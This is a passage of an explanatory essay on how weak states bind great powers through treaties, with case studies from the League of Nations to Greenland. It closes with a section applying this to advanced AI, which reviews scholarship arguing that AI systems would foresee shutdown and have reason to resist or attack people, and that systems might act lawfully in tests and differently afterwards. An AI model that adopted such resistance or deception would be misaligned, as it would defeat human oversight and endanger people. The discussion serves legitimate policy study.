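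A great power that leaves a treaty escapes its duties under it, usually after a notice period, but loses its vote. Small states can no longer question it in meetings, sue it under the treaty or count on its money. However, they no longer have to weaken every text to win its agreement, and they can keep applying the rules to one another. They seldom have legal grounds to object to the withdrawal. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) notes that withdrawal clauses are pervasive, so most states that leave a treaty are using a right it gave them.

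A great power that violates a treaty without withdrawing from it is still bound by it. If it invades a neighbour while it belongs to the United Nations, it has broken the UN Charter. The victim can take its legal claim to any court or assembly that will hear it, and other governments have grounds for imposing sanctions. But they have to organize their response in an institution where the violator is still a member and may hold a veto.

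Forum-shifting, or moving a subject to another institution, is harder to object to because the great power doesn't break a rule or leave an institution. In the 1980s developing countries had a majority in the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyrights, so the United States pursued stricter rules in the GATT trade talks instead. Those talks led to the intellectual-property agreement described earlier, though developing countries still have their majority in the UN agency.

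In *The Empire's New Clothes*, Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue that powerful states deliberately keep international law fragmented. These states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, negotiate them at one-time or infrequent conferences, and give officials and judges little independent authority. When a body becomes too responsive to weaker states, they create a new one or switch to another that already exists.

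Fragmentation hurts weak states partly because it makes it harder for them to trade votes. Suppose an assembly has 100 members. Thirty island states want limits on emissions, 30 cotton exporters want an end to farm subsidies, and the other 40 oppose both. If the islands and the cotton exporters each abstain on the other's proposal, both proposals lose by 30 votes to 40. If they support each other, both pass by 60 to 40. But if a climate conference deals with emissions and a trade body deals with cotton, the cotton exporters have to vote for the islands' proposal now and trust different officials in another city to support theirs later.

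Benvenisti and Downs concede that much of the fragmentation among international institutions began by accident, because the Allied powers created separate bodies for problems as they arose. Weak states also shop for forums, as Mauritius did when it went from one court to another over the Chagos Islands. But a great power that changes forums can take its market and money with it. Viola explains in *US Strategies of Institutional Adaptation in the Face of Hegemonic Decline* why the United States has a growing incentive to do this. A deal with a few like-minded states gives it what Gruber calls go-it-alone power over the states left out.

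A great power can also replace international law with its own. Krisch (2004), in *Imperial International Law*, found that dominant states use international law where it suits them, withdraw where it constrains them too much, and then use domestic law to govern people abroad. In 2025, for example, the United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, which it never joined. The sanctions, on which small states had no vote, cut the judges off from American banks and companies. Krisch uses his historical cases to illustrate the pattern rather than test it, because there have been too few hegemons to compare.

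### How often do states leave?

Withdrawals from international organizations are rare. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026), which covers 198 countries and 534 organizations, reports 488 exits since 1914, drawn mainly from press reports. About four in five were withdrawals, and the rest were forced suspensions. There were 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase.

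States were more likely to leave international institutions when their preferences had moved away from those of other members and when their power was declining relative to others. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see most withdrawals as a last attempt to bargain. A declining state has more leverage today than it will have in ten years, so it has reason to make a drastic threat now, while a rising state can wait. This complicates Ikenberry's theory that a victorious power builds institutions because they will keep serving it after it declines, since that decline may also tempt it to leave them.

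By some counts, governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, then dropped the threat after obtaining better terms for the United States. He also threatened to leave NATO that year, and other members sped up their planned increases in defence spending. Such threats would achieve little for most states, but they worked for the United States because other members feared its departure.

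Daßler and colleagues report that exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely. But they argue that declining powers now use vetoes and exit rights to extort concessions or sabotage organizations, although founders wrote these provisions into treaties to reassure the weak. One of their remedies is an exit clause with special penalties for powerful members. This would directly make leaving less attractive to a great power, but one that was thinking of leaving would hardly agree to it.

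Populism and nationalism do not consistently predict withdrawal in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data. Researchers disagree about whether organizations with more authority lose more members. If they did, small states would have to choose between restraining a great power and keeping it in the organization, because the rules most able to restrain it would also be the most likely to make it leave.

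The steady number of withdrawals is only mildly reassuring, because the total gives equal weight to Canada's departure from the International Exhibitions Bureau to save money and an American departure from the World Health Organization (WHO).

### Japan, Germany and Italy leave the League

The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to keep the peace, lost three great powers in less than five years. One was Japan, which had occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931 and set up a puppet state there. In February 1933 the League's Assembly voted 42 to 1 for a report that refused to recognize this state. Japan cast the only vote against and gave notice the next month that it would leave the League. It kept both Manchuria and the Pacific islands it governed on the League's behalf.

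Germany announced in October 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, in a dispute over how soon it could have the same weapons as other powers. It did not openly break the limits on its armed forces until 1935.

Italy stayed in the League of Nations when it invaded Ethiopia, another member, in October 1935. The League declared Italy the aggressor and organized economic sanctions. The Italian army needed oil, but the sanctions left it out, largely because Britain and France still hoped for Italy's help against Germany. Italy completed its conquest in May 1936, the League lifted the sanctions in July, and Italy did not give notice of withdrawal until December 1937.

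Japan had already attacked China, and Italy had already attacked Ethiopia, before either power left the League. About fifty governments joined the League's sanctions against Italy, which was the kind of coalition small states hope for. It failed because its strongest members would not impose the one measure that might have stopped the war.

In July 1938 Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and four Nordic countries declared that they would decide for themselves whether to join any future League of Nations sanctions. A duty to punish aggressors had become dangerous for a small state once the great powers no longer reliably took part.

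Several Latin American and smaller European states left altogether. By the time the League dissolved in April 1946, it had 23 members, down from a peak of 58, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*

### American withdrawals since January 2025

The United States has announced far more departures since 2025 than under any earlier administration. The table lists the main ones. The dates for the two climate treaties come from the United Nations' notices to their members, *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) and *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

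| Treaty or organization | Notice or announcement | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | July 2025 | 31 December 2026 |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |
| 65 other bodies | 7 January 2026 | Depends on each body's rules |

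On 7 January 2026, Trump signed a list of 66 bodies from which the United States would withdraw, including the convention. *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the full list, with 35 organizations outside the UN and 31 inside it. For the UN bodies, withdrawal means that the United States stops taking part in them and funding them, as far as the law permits. Trump's review of other organizations and treaties was still going on when he signed.

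The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) argues that these organizations no longer serve American interests. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them wasteful, badly run or "captured by the interests of actors advancing their own agendas".

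The list of 66 bodies that the United States is leaving makes its withdrawal look broader than it is. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations and that only a handful of these are on the list. Others on the list are forums, funds or offices with no member states, such as the UN University, so no country can formally leave them. The United States is staying in the UN, where it has a Security Council veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes. It is leaving smaller bodies where it has less influence, which supports the realist view that great powers value institutions they can control.

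Some of those bodies matter a good deal to small states. They include the Pacific islands' environment programme, the UN's economic commissions for Africa and for Latin America and the Caribbean, and the International Law Commission, which drafts treaties and clarifies existing law.

The most immediate problem is lost funding. The United States usually pays 22% of the climate convention secretariat's budget, according to Nukta's *UN confirms US withdrawal from Paris agreement* (2025). Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to help cover the American share. The WHO also lost its largest donor, the United States, which left owing about $260 million. WHO members agreed in May 2025 to raise their regular dues by 20%, and China promised $500 million over five years, but the organization still cut its planned budget by about a fifth. A small state that keeps a health programme may become more dependent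 on another great power as a result.

Other governments have not followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Even Argentina has stayed, although its president, Javier Milei, is close to Trump (The Brussels Times, *US leaves Paris climate agreement again*, 2026). The only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen (The Independent, *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*, 2026). No other country has announced that it will leave the underlying convention, the UNFCCC (Carbon Brief, *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*). According to Sadasivam's *2025* (2025), other countries, led by China, built renewable energy while the United States isolated itself.

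A climate treaty has to reduce emissions as well as keep its members. The Brussels Times cites an estimate by Climate Action Tracker, a research group, that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will add 0.1°C to global warming. In the autumn of 2026 a UN report named the United States as a big reason the world was losing ground, according to KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*. Leaving also did not end American influence over the remaining members. Within weeks of its departure, the United States was urging other governments to make Vanuatu drop its climate resolution.

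The United States may return, as it did after both of its earlier exits from UNESCO, under Ronald Reagan and in Trump's first term. It rejoined in 2023 partly to keep China from shaping the agency's standards in its absence. At the UN climate talks in Türkiye in November 2026, an 18-member U.S. House delegation pressed for renewed cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

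The United States could find it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement next time. AP explains that Presidents Obama and Biden relied on the Senate's approval of the 1992 climate convention to join the agreement without asking the Senate again. A future president may also have to settle whether that approval still allows the country to rejoin the convention.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see a possible benefit in the US withdrawal from the WHO, because they doubt that its members could have adopted such a broad treaty on preparing for pandemics in May 2025 if the United States had taken part. This is plausible but speculative, because governments had been negotiating the text for three years before the United States gave notice. The treaty also can't oblige the United States, home to several of the largest drug companies, to share vaccines.

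### Russia leaves the Council of Europe

Russia's departure from the Council of Europe shows what can remain of a court's authority after a great power leaves. The Council is separate from the European Union and has 46 members. People who think a member has violated their rights can sue it at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

Russia had already used the threat of leaving the Council of Europe as leverage. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's parliamentary assembly took away its delegates' votes. Russia stopped paying its dues in 2017 and hinted that it might leave. In 2019 the assembly restored the votes, although Russia still held Crimea. Many members feared that Russians would otherwise lose access to the European Court of Human Rights, so Russia's leverage came partly from other governments' concern for Russian citizens.

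Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended this tolerance. The Council suspended Russia the day after the invasion began. Russia announced its withdrawal on 15 March, and the other governments expelled it with immediate effect on 16 March.

The European Court of Human Rights kept the power to judge anything Russia had done before 16 September 2022, when more than 17,000 cases were pending. In July 2025 it found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down a Malaysian airliner in 2014, which killed 298 people. Russian law now forbids carrying out any of the court's judgments that became binding after 15 March 2022, and Russia does not pay the compensation the court awards.

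Russia's exit thus ended the court's protection of Russians from later violations, but earlier victims kept their claims. Those claims may still be worth something. European countries hold large frozen Russian assets, and in December 2025 more than thirty governments signed a convention to set up a commission that would decide compensation for Ukraine. Nobody has yet settled where the money for that compensation would come from.

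### What did Ukraine get for its nuclear weapons?

Ukraine, which is weaker than Russia but not small, inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In Budapest on 5 December 1994, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in return.

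The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to ask the Security Council to help Ukraine if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against it. The American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend the country.

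Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea, and when Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, Russia refused to attend. Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state with which Russia had no agreement. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country.

The compliance condition, *c* ≤ δ(*b* − *o*), helps explain why the memorandum was so weak. By 1996 Ukraine had handed over its warheads and could not take them back. Russia would keep them whether or not it complied, so the benefit of the arrangement, *b*, was about equal to Russia's outside option, *o*, and the memorandum alone gave Russia no reason to accept any cost of compliance, *c*.

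The twenty years of peace before 2014 don't show that the assurances delayed an attack. Russia was much weaker for most of that time, it leased a naval base in Crimea, and several Ukrainian governments were friendly to Moscow.

Law helped rally other countries against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though mostly through the UN Charter's ban on conquest. *The End of the US-Backed International Order* cites work by Ingrid Brunk and Monica Hakimi linking the ban on annexation to the foundations of modern international law. In March 2022 the General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves and sent Ukraine weapons. They might have done much of this for their own security, but the invasion's illegality made it easier to ask countries far from Russia for support.

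That support has been hard to sustain. In February 2025, a new resolution on the war received only 93 votes. Eighteen countries voted against it, including Russia and the United States, both of which had given Ukraine assurances in 1994.

### Greenland

Denmark, with about 6 million people, faced pressure over Greenland from its most powerful ally, the United States. Greenland has about 57,000 inhabitants and governs itself within the Danish kingdom. In 1916 the United States declared that it would not object if Denmark extended its interests to the whole island, and a 1951 defence agreement lets American forces operate there.

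In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out military or economic force to acquire Greenland. He renewed his demand a year later, days after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When the *New York Times* asked what limited his power abroad, he answered "my own morality".

The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American attack on a NATO country would end the alliance. Several European allies sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland. On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs of 10%, rising to 25% in June, until the United States could buy the island. The European Union discussed retaliation. On 21 January Trump ruled out force, and after meeting NATO's secretary general he dropped the tariffs and announced the framework of a future agreement.

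Any of several things may have changed his mind. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, and some Republican senators opposed the plan. Nobody outside the White House knows whether he ever seriously intended to use force.

Denmark's legal ties nevertheless changed the calculation in ways that the Budapest memorandum could not. An attack would have endangered an alliance that still benefits the United States every year, so *b* was well above zero. The 1951 agreement already gave the United States most of the military access it could want, which made *c*, what it would lose by leaving Greenland to the Greenlanders, fairly small. Denmark's membership of NATO and the European Union also gave its neighbours a stake in the dispute and the means to respond within days.

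Denmark still made a concession while the pressure continued, promising billions of kroner in extra Arctic defence spending, as Washington had wanted. The Greenland and Ukraine cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of law. Russia was willing to fight a large war for Ukraine, but there is little sign that American voters or generals wanted one over Greenland.

### Do organizations outlive a great power's exit?

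Most international organizations survive when a member leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014 and found no general link between withdrawals and an organization's death. Although 136 of the organizations died, only 7% of those deaths followed a withdrawal.

A founder's departure is more dangerous. One estimate implies that it multiplies by about five the risk that the institution will die in the following year, although the plausible range is 1.4 to nearly 20. But a founder's exit can also be a symptom of wider changes. Members left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in eastern Europe, because the Cold War was ending, which would have destroyed the alliance anyway.

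More surprisingly, they found that organizations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. The estimated effect reduces the risk almost to zero, probably because few if any organizations died straight after such exits, rather than because losing a rich member helped them. The simple counts are more informative. Of the 51 organizations that lost an economically powerful member, 44 survived. The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011. None of them died, and it later rejoined six.

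The United Nations Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and reorganized. Britain and Germany stayed because of these reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight other countries followed over the next five years. By contrast, the International Bauxite Association, which tried to coordinate producers of aluminium ore, collapsed after losing Australia, the source of 30% of the world's supply.

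When a great power withdraws, the remaining members can manage without its money more easily than they can control its share of the problem. Withdrawal therefore hurts climate agreements, because the United States is one of the largest emitters. It does less harm to bodies that set technical standards or share information among the remaining members.

The test for survival in these data is also easy to pass. An organization needs only three members, a secretariat and one full meeting every ten years. The League of Nations passed this test throughout the Second World War. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge that future research should look at what organizations still achieve after a withdrawal.

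### Has binding failed?

The events of the past few years give pessimists a strong case. Russia has tried to conquer a country whose borders it had promised to respect, and the United States has seized a foreign president and threatened an ally. None of this would surprise the historian Perry Anderson. New Left Review's *The Laws That Rule Us* sets out his argument that the most powerful states dictate the content of international law, and that it is "neither truthfully international nor genuinely law".

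Review of Democracy's *The Difficult Target* (2026) objects that if such failures could end international law, it would have ended countless times before. Restraint is also only part of the law's purpose, because it enables states to act, for instance by recognizing their borders and treaties. This fairly answers the claim that international law has ended, but it is less comforting to a small state that wanted the law to restrain a great power.

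On the more hopeful view, the remaining members can keep rules in force without the power that left. The Paris Agreement and the World Trade Organization's substitute appeals system both work this way. *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) offers a theoretical reason to expect this in trade. In its model, only a hegemon can establish a rules-based system, but later leaders that are not hegemons may uphold it because they expect to lose the lead one day. This happens only if countries are patient, leadership changes often, and the cost of establishing the rules is moderate.

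The two views are partly about different things. Small states can apply rules to one another after a great power leaves, and they gain from doing so. But to restrain the great power, a coalition has to control something that power still wants, as NATO's European members did over Greenland.

HCSS's *Breakdown of the international order* (2026), written after a workshop of policymakers and scholars in The Hague, argues that the order is breaking into overlapping systems and that small and middle powers can no longer simply align with a leader. Coalitions will probably vary by subject. On trade, some small states may rely on the European Union or China to uphold the rules, and they will then need ways to bind those powers too.

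## Could human law bind AI systems more capable than people?

If companies build AI systems more capable than people, humanity could be in the position of a small state facing a great power. People could not count on winning by force, so they would have to rely on rules that the stronger side had some reason to keep, such as contracts, property rights and court orders.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) comes close to this comparison but treats people and AIs as two rival powers rather than as a weak state and a strong one. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein suggest that legal rights for AIs could reduce the danger of conflict for the same reason that legal rights do in international relations. The economist Robin Hanson instead compares people to retirees choosing a country to live in. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues,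 2025) is about law alone and argues that designers should build AI systems that obey it.

These writers are concerned with AI agents, meaning systems that can make and carry out plans with little supervision. Such a system is misaligned if it pursues goals that people don't want it to. The arguments below depend only on how the system behaves, so they apply even if it isn't conscious or hostile.

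### The legal status of AI systems today

An AI system currently has no legal rights or duties. As Salib and Goldstein explain, it is the property of the company that makes it, which may copy, alter or delete it at will. Courts and police will protect the company's control. The system can't own money, make an enforceable contract or sue, and any payment it earns belongs to its owner.

An AI system can't break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues compare AI systems to animals, whose actions may cause harm but are never illegal. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, including a company. In 2014 a New York court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced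 robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission did not take up the idea.

Salib and Goldstein's main precedent is companies, which are not human but own property and pursue their own aims. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law controls companies by controlling the people through whom they act. A judge can imprison a company's director, for example, but an AI system acting alone has no director. The history of company law is therefore better evidence that non-humans can hold rights than that penalties would restrain them.

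### Turning a conflict into trade

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes conflict likely. A company will want to shut down or retrain an AI system whose goals overlap only partly with its own, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. A system that can plan ahead will foresee this and have a reason to resist, since being shut down would prevent it from reaching its goals. It can also expect the government to take the company's side.

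They model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting an AI down. The table gives each side's payoffs.

| | People attack | People ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs ignore people | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 |

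If people ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000, although they could each have had 3,000. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs.

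In setting the payoffs, Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker takes what the loser had, that fighting destroys some of it, and that attacking is better than being attacked. They accept that other games might describe the situation, but chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AIs with punishment would achieve little here, since they already expect people to shut them down. Promising not to delete them might help. In one version, people exploit the AIs but treat them well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to the AIs, more than the 1,000 they would get from mutual attack, and people keep 3,500. But if a one-sided attack brought people only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal would work, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 and people would need to keep more than 3,000, which together exceed the 3,999 available. The AIs would also have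 reason to doubt the promise, because people would lose whatever the AIs gained from it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue when harmed. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and each side would gain from the exchange. A contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains like the vaccine deal, and an attack would end this trade and the benefits each side got from it.

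In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking a peaceful partner. With that many exchanges, both sides do best by trading, as long as each expects the other to trade too.

This calculation leaves out discounting. In a note, Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed before cooperation was worth more than an attack. That is true only if the two sides discount the future very little. If δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, which is less than an attack.

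The proposal is much more plausible if the two sides trade often. With one exchange a day, the AIs would have to value a gain next year at about 80% or more of the same gain today (0.9994 to the power of 365). With one exchange a year, the minimum would be 99.94%. Larger gains from each bargain would also make the proposal more plausible.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side may attack because it fears that the other will. Suppose a side that trades gets 6,000 if the other side also trades and nothing if the other side attacks, while a side that attacks gets 5,000 if the other trades and 1,000 if the other attacks. Trading is then the better choice only if the other side is at least 50% likely to trade. If lasting trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while AIs are still easy to control, partly because giving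 up that control would be a sacrifice and therefore a believable sign that people meant to cooperate.

Research links trade to peace between human groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it credible that trade can promote peace, but the groups studied had similar needs, and neither could easily do without the other permanently.

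### If people have little to offer

The condition for a great power's restraint was *c* ≤ δ(*b* − *o*). For an AI system, *b* is what it gains each year from an arrangement with people, *o* is what it could get without them, and *c* is what it gives up by leaving them and their property alone.

Let *b* be 10 and δ be 0.9. While the system needs people to make its chips and run its power stations, *o* might be 2, and the system would give up as much as 7.2 a year to keep their cooperation. Once robots can do nearly all of this work, *o* might rise to 9.8, and the limit would fall to 0.18. The land and energy people use would probably be worth more than that to the system. As *b* − *o* approaches zero, so does the restraint people can obtain by threatening to stop cooperating. Antigua had this problem when it tried to pressure the United States.

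People may be in a worse position than Antigua, which could still complain after the United States ignored the ruling. The condition assumes that the weaker side survives a breach and can withhold cooperation afterwards. People could not punish an AI that had permanently disempowered them.

Salib and Goldstein reply that human work could stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour but charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring the accountant.

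The economist Noah Smith has applied the same reasoning to AI. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any human technician, but the chips controlling its robots would then be unavailable for finding primes. If chips are its scarcest resource, it does better to hire people, who don't need AI chips to live. In exchange, it could give them something it can produce easily, such as medical discoveries. Making the system more intelligent would not end this trade, because its chips would become even more valuable for finding primes.

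They acknowledge that the argument fails if the system is short of energy instead. People need energy too, and the system would get more out of it than they would, so its best choice would be to take the supply for itself.

Comparative advantage also assumes that the lawyer and the accountant each keep what they own. If the lawyer could seize the accountant's office without consequence and rent it out for $1,000 a month, the $200 she saves by hiring the accountant to do a tax return wouldn't stop her. So the gains from trade would deter an AI from taking people's property only if their work were worth more to it than everything it could take, minus what it would lose by taking it.

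How much AIs would lose by fighting people depends on how strong the AIs are. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. But if the AIs were 95% likely to win and the war would destroy only 2%, they could expect about 93% from fighting. People could then hope to keep at most about 7% by agreement.

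Salib and Goldstein accept that law would give no protection against an AI that could defeat people with almost no losses and had no use for them. They think rights matter for the wide range of weaker systems that are still dangerous but have something to lose. Because an AI could use property to become stronger, they would combine the rights with duties. AIs would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, and they might have to keep records of how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

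They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, and suggest preparing ways to shut them down or, in an emergency, to cripple advanced chip production. Even an unreliable off switch could deter an attack by making it riskier, which would lower *o* in the condition.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that granting the rights is more likely to reduce danger than to increase it, but they assume that conflict is practically certain without the rights. If people could control such systems in other ways, there would be less conflict for the rights to prevent, and the wealth AIs gained from the rights would be a larger part of the risk.

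### Law that AIs need among themselves

Hanson starts from the possibility that people will have few useful skills to offer. His blog post *Prefer Law to Values* compares people in an age of vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees mainly need their new neighbours to respect property rights, and don't need them to want their labour. The passage that the Foresight Institute reposted also suggests that people's "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable place in the robots' world.

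He thinks robots might respect those rights because they would need law themselves. Many separate AIs would have disputes over property and debts, and would want to settle them without fighting. If the same law protected people, an AI that proposed to seize human property would give other AIs reason to worry about their own.

Hanson argues in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that fear of a "slippery slope" makes a first round of organized theft look much riskier, since those who join in may be the next victims. A group that is well integrated into society is also harder to rob. Its members would hear of the plan early, retaliate against those behind it and suggest other targets, and losing them would disrupt many people's affairs. As long as robots stay integrated and gain power gradually under a shared law, he sees no more reason for them to exterminate people than for us to exterminate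 retirees.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he advises letting people and robots live intermingled, so that natural alliances include members of both, and using similar institutions to keep peace within each group and between them. He had made these points by April 2010 in a comment on a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, according to his later post *Chalmers Reply #2*.

The argument changes what *b* includes. Even if people contribute nothing, AIs that break the law protecting people risk losing the much larger benefits that AIs get from one another. Suppose that human property would be worth 5 a year to the AIs and that their shared law is worth 1,000 a year. Taking the property gains them 5 every year but carries a probability *p* that the law will collapse from next year on. With δ at 0.9, they should leave people alone if 0.9 × 1,000 × *p* is at least 5, which requires a *p* of about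 0.6% or more. If *p* is only 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.9 a year and the AIs do better by taking the property.

So people's safety depends on whether AIs could agree to exclude them and nobody else. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes law as an arrangement in which an overwhelmingly strong group crushes anyone who tries to dominate someone weaker. The objection is that this works only until a majority, weighted by power, decides to make an exception for "the puny humans". Majorities today could also rob minorities, but mostly don't. The post raises the question of whether that restraint comes from institutions in general or from human traits, such as empathy and conformism, that AIs may lack.

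Historical evidence supports both sides. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Lenders could not recover their money from imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. Robbing one group damaged trade for others, as Hanson would expect.

The Cherokee had the opposite experience in the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 American soldiers drove most of the Cherokee from their land. Property and contract law continued to work among white Americans, who could see that the exception did not apply to them. Hanson's advice about living intermingled is meant to prevent such a clear dividing line, but people and data centres are easy to tell apart.

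Others doubt that law is the right thing to aim for. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, another LessWrong post, argues that having an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better than trading with one that had different values. It is hard to dispute that this outcome would be better, but law might still be useful if nobody could reliably build such an AI, or if someone tried and failed.

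### Designing systems to obey

O'Keefe and colleagues would have AI agents obey the law whether or not they benefit from doing so. An agent should be loyal to the person or organization it works for, but refuse to break the law for them. Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They want agents in high-stakes settings to follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and to have "a strong motivation to obey the law" among their basic drives.

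Their main example is government, where the danger comes from people as well as machines. A human official may refuse an unlawful order, but AI agents built only to be loyal, which they call "AI henchmen", would carry it out. Suing afterwards may not help, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state. The proposal is therefore largely about restraining the people who use AI, though if it worked, it would restrain the systems too.

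Salib and Goldstein try to make cooperation with people more valuable to an AI, while O'Keefe and colleagues try to reduce what the AI gives up by obeying the law (*c* in the condition). An AI strongly motivated to obey the law gives up little by doing so, and would obey even if people had little to offer it in trade and could not punish it. Robert Jervis similarly argued that international institutions influence states mainly by shaping what their leaders want.

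If people rely only on designing AI systems to obey the law, compliance depends entirely on that design working. Salib and Goldstein start from the premise that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people want, and obeying the law is one of those goals. A system might also behave lawfully in tests and differently afterwards. If the training fails unnoticed, the system will have no reason to obey unless people have created another one.

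A commenter on O'Keefe's earlier series, which began with *Law-Following AI 1*, doubted that law added anything, because an AI that follows human preferences would obey obviously good laws anyway. O'Keefe answered that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it and pursued their own objectives. His position is stronger when people's preferences conflict. If an owner wants an AI to defraud a competitor, the law protects the competitor, whose preferences the AI has no instruction to follow.

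The law-following AI proposal would give AIs legal duties without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation and looks for existing examples in Spanish law. Spain already taxes some entities that have no legal personality, such as an estate that no heir has yet accepted. People ultimately bear these duties, so they are only a partial precedent. Scholars have not settled the details. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes discussions among more than forty of them without claiming a consensus.

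A system that obeys the law will also obey changes to it. Capable AIs could draft bills, advise ministers and persuade voters without doing anything illegal, and a legislature that depended on them might gradually give away people's protections. Control of lawmaking would then matter as much as it does in an international organization. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have political rights. They note that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship can't vote in many elections but can still have secure property, because governments gain from dealing with them. People might one day have to rely on the same kind of security.

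### How AIs differ from great powers

States have no government above them, but AIs will begin under one. Salib and Goldstein use this difference to answer realists such as Mearsheimer, who doubt that law restrains the strong. Company managers, judges and police officers respond to domestic law. For example, a judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract if a statute treats the AI as property, even if enforcing it would be wise. This is a good reason to think that law can shape the early relationship between people and AIs, but a weaker reason to expect the same law to hold once AIs are more powerful than the officials who enforce it.

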